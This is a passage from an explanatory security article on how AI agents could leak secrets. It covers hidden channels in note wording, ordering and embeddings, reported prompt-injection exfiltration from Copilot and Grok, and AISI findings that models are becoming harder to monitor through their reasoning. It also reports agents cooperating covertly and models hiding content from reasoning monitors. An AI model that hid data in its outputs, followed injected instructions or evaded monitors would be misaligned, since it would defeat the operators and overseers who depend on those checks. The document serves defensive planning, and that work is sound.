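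Rewording the agent's notes doesn't change which facts the agent chose to include. The agent could mention the date of a complaint in some notes and omit it from others, and a faithful rewrite would preserve that difference.

The order of the notes is a larger gap. A thousand different notes can go into a database in 1,000! orders, so the order alone can carry up to

log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits,

or about 1,066 bytes. That is more than twice as much as the wording. The agent would need to be free to choose the order, and the reader would need to see record numbers or exact times. The embedding service can close this channel cheaply by collecting notes into batches, shuffling them and storing only the date.

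Rewording the notes takes more work. For a thousand notes of 200 tokens each, the second model has to read 200,000 tokens and write about as many. The model may also change an amount, a name or a legal phrase, so someone has to check the results, and the operator can't use rewording on contracts or program code where the exact wording matters. Search may get slightly better or worse, because the embeddings now represent the second model's sentences. If the company keeps the agent's original notes for investigators, anyone who can read them can still read the message.

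For routine records, a form is simpler. If the agent fills in fields such as "refund", "approved" and "3 May" from fixed lists, it has no wording to choose. A company can also stop agents that handle secrets from writing to any database that outsiders can read. This prevents the agents from hiding secrets there through wording, order or choice of facts, but it rules out some useful agents, such as one that reads internal records to write answers for customers.

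### How assistants have actually leaked data

The leaks that security researchers demonstrated in AI assistants during 2026 were much simpler. The data went out through links and web requests, and no one had to alter a vector.

In one of two cases that became public in August, the security company Varonis found that a crafted link could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant run an attacker's instructions and send out data from connected applications. According to Breached.company, these applications included Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar, and the attack needed only one click. Microsoft released a fix on 18 August, about eight months after Varonis reported the flaw.

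Accounts differ on which products were vulnerable. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, names both the consumer version and the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The United Nations University (UNU) and Breached.company say the flaw affected only the consumer version.

In the other August case, a researcher at the security firm Adversa put encrypted instructions on a web page. When Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, summarised the page, it decrypted and followed the instructions, sending the user's personal data to an outside address. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that safety filters typically scan incoming text as it arrives, so they miss instructions that are readable only after decryption. Grok was still leaking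 data when the story appeared, although its developers had known of the problem since June.

Another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, could let attackers steal data through the assistant's own search function. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes how a link on a genuine Microsoft domain made Copilot look up data that the user was allowed to see and add it to outgoing web requests. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, password reset links and login codes among the data at risk.

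In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, none of which required the victim to click anything. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. When the user later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three ways data got out: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code got data out even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November.

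These attacks are researchers' demonstrations of what can go wrong in real products. Cato, the company behind *ReLeak*, knows of no criminal use of its three attacks, and Breached.company reports no evidence that criminals have exploited the August Copilot flaw.

The ReLeak attacks also show the risk of relying on limits on an agent's database access. Copilot needed only to read the malicious email, and the data left through another tool. Signatures and recomputation would not have detected the problem.

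None of these studies shows a model hiding data in embeddings of its own accord. People planned all the attacks and set up the hidden-vector experiments. Wanger's attacker is a human engineer, Westphal and colleagues trained their models to leak, and Kaur and colleagues prepared the collusion signal.

However, AI agents have cooperated covertly. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Operators therefore have some reason to plan for an agent that hides information without a human accomplice, even if it is unlikely to start with vectors.

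### What the UK AI Security Institute found

If an agent hid a message in its notes, its written reasoning might reveal it. A monitor could notice the agent working out which word stands for which bit. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, suggests that this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

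The first of two tests that bear directly on hidden information measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) ("AI learns mental arithmetic and can evade monitoring") that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model had solved would take about 6 minutes. Choosing one of 16 wordings from a fixed code looks far easier than solving either kind of problem, so a capable model might not need to write out any steps to do it.

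In the second test, researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. A monitor may therefore be able to find the code in the agent's reasoning about the thousand notes. If the agent writes even 30 words of reasoning about each note, it has to keep the code out of 30,000 words.

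The models in that test were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in normal use. When monitors saw only the models' actions, recent models also evaded them more often than earlier models did.

Developers report similar trends. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes and reports that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing their reasoning down. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies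 for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. Copying a whole database fits that description better than hiding information in the choice between "customer" and "client". The agent's reasoning may not reveal a code hidden in its word choices, so an operator would do better to limit what the agent can read and who can read its notes.

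### Practical measures and what they cost

The most useful step is to have a trusted service compute every embedding, so that agents submit only text. Agents then can't hide information in the digits of the vectors. The company has to run the service separately from the agents and from the people who manage them, and agents can't add a new note until the service has computed its embedding. If the service stops working, agents can't add anything to the database.

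For this to work, the database must also reject vectors from anyone else. This wouldn't hinder most agents, but a team would need an exception each time it moved a collection from another database or imported embeddings it had bought. The operator can then recompute the imported vectors, or at least a random sample, before making them searchable.

If the source texts are kept, monitors can recompute the embeddings and investigators can read what an agent wrote. The texts add little storage, since a 500-token chunk takes up roughly 2,000 bytes, compared with 12,288 for a vector of 3,072 numbers. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a company may have promised to delete the text. In that case it should delete the embedding too, since inversion may recover part of the text.

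Logs should record who reads raw vectors, exports collections or copies backups. In Wanger's survey, Pinecone and Weaviate log access, Qdrant and Milvus log it only partially, and Chroma doesn't log it. These logs take up space, and someone has to review them. If they include the text of queries, they also become a new store of sensitive information and a new place where an agent that can only search the database could leave a message.

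An agent that answers questions needs the text of the search results, not the vectors. The operator can therefore withhold raw vectors from agents with almost no downside, which makes any payload hidden in their digits much harder to collect.

### Should simpler leaks come first?

A security team with limited time could reasonably ignore hidden data in embeddings for now. An agent that can open web pages can put the entire encryption key into one web address, as 64 ordinary characters. Hiding the key in the wording of notes takes 64 notes, a code agreed in advance and a reader with access to the database. The Copilot and Grok leaks all used web addresses.

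Wanger's attacker uses vectors only because other controls already block the documents from being sent out. This is a good reason for a company with those controls to protect its vectors, but a weak one for a company whose assistant can still send data to any web address.

The company should first restrict the addresses that its agents can contact, and test the restriction instead of trusting the documentation, since a documented block failed in Microsoft's case. It should also treat retrieved emails and web pages as untrusted. At the same time, it can block direct vector writes and raw-vector reads, which for most companies means changing permissions. Signing and recomputing every vector takes more work, and makes sense once the company has blocked the easier ways to send data out, if a leaked key would do serious damage. Rewording every note is worth the effort only where an agent has to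 read secrets and also write for outsiders.
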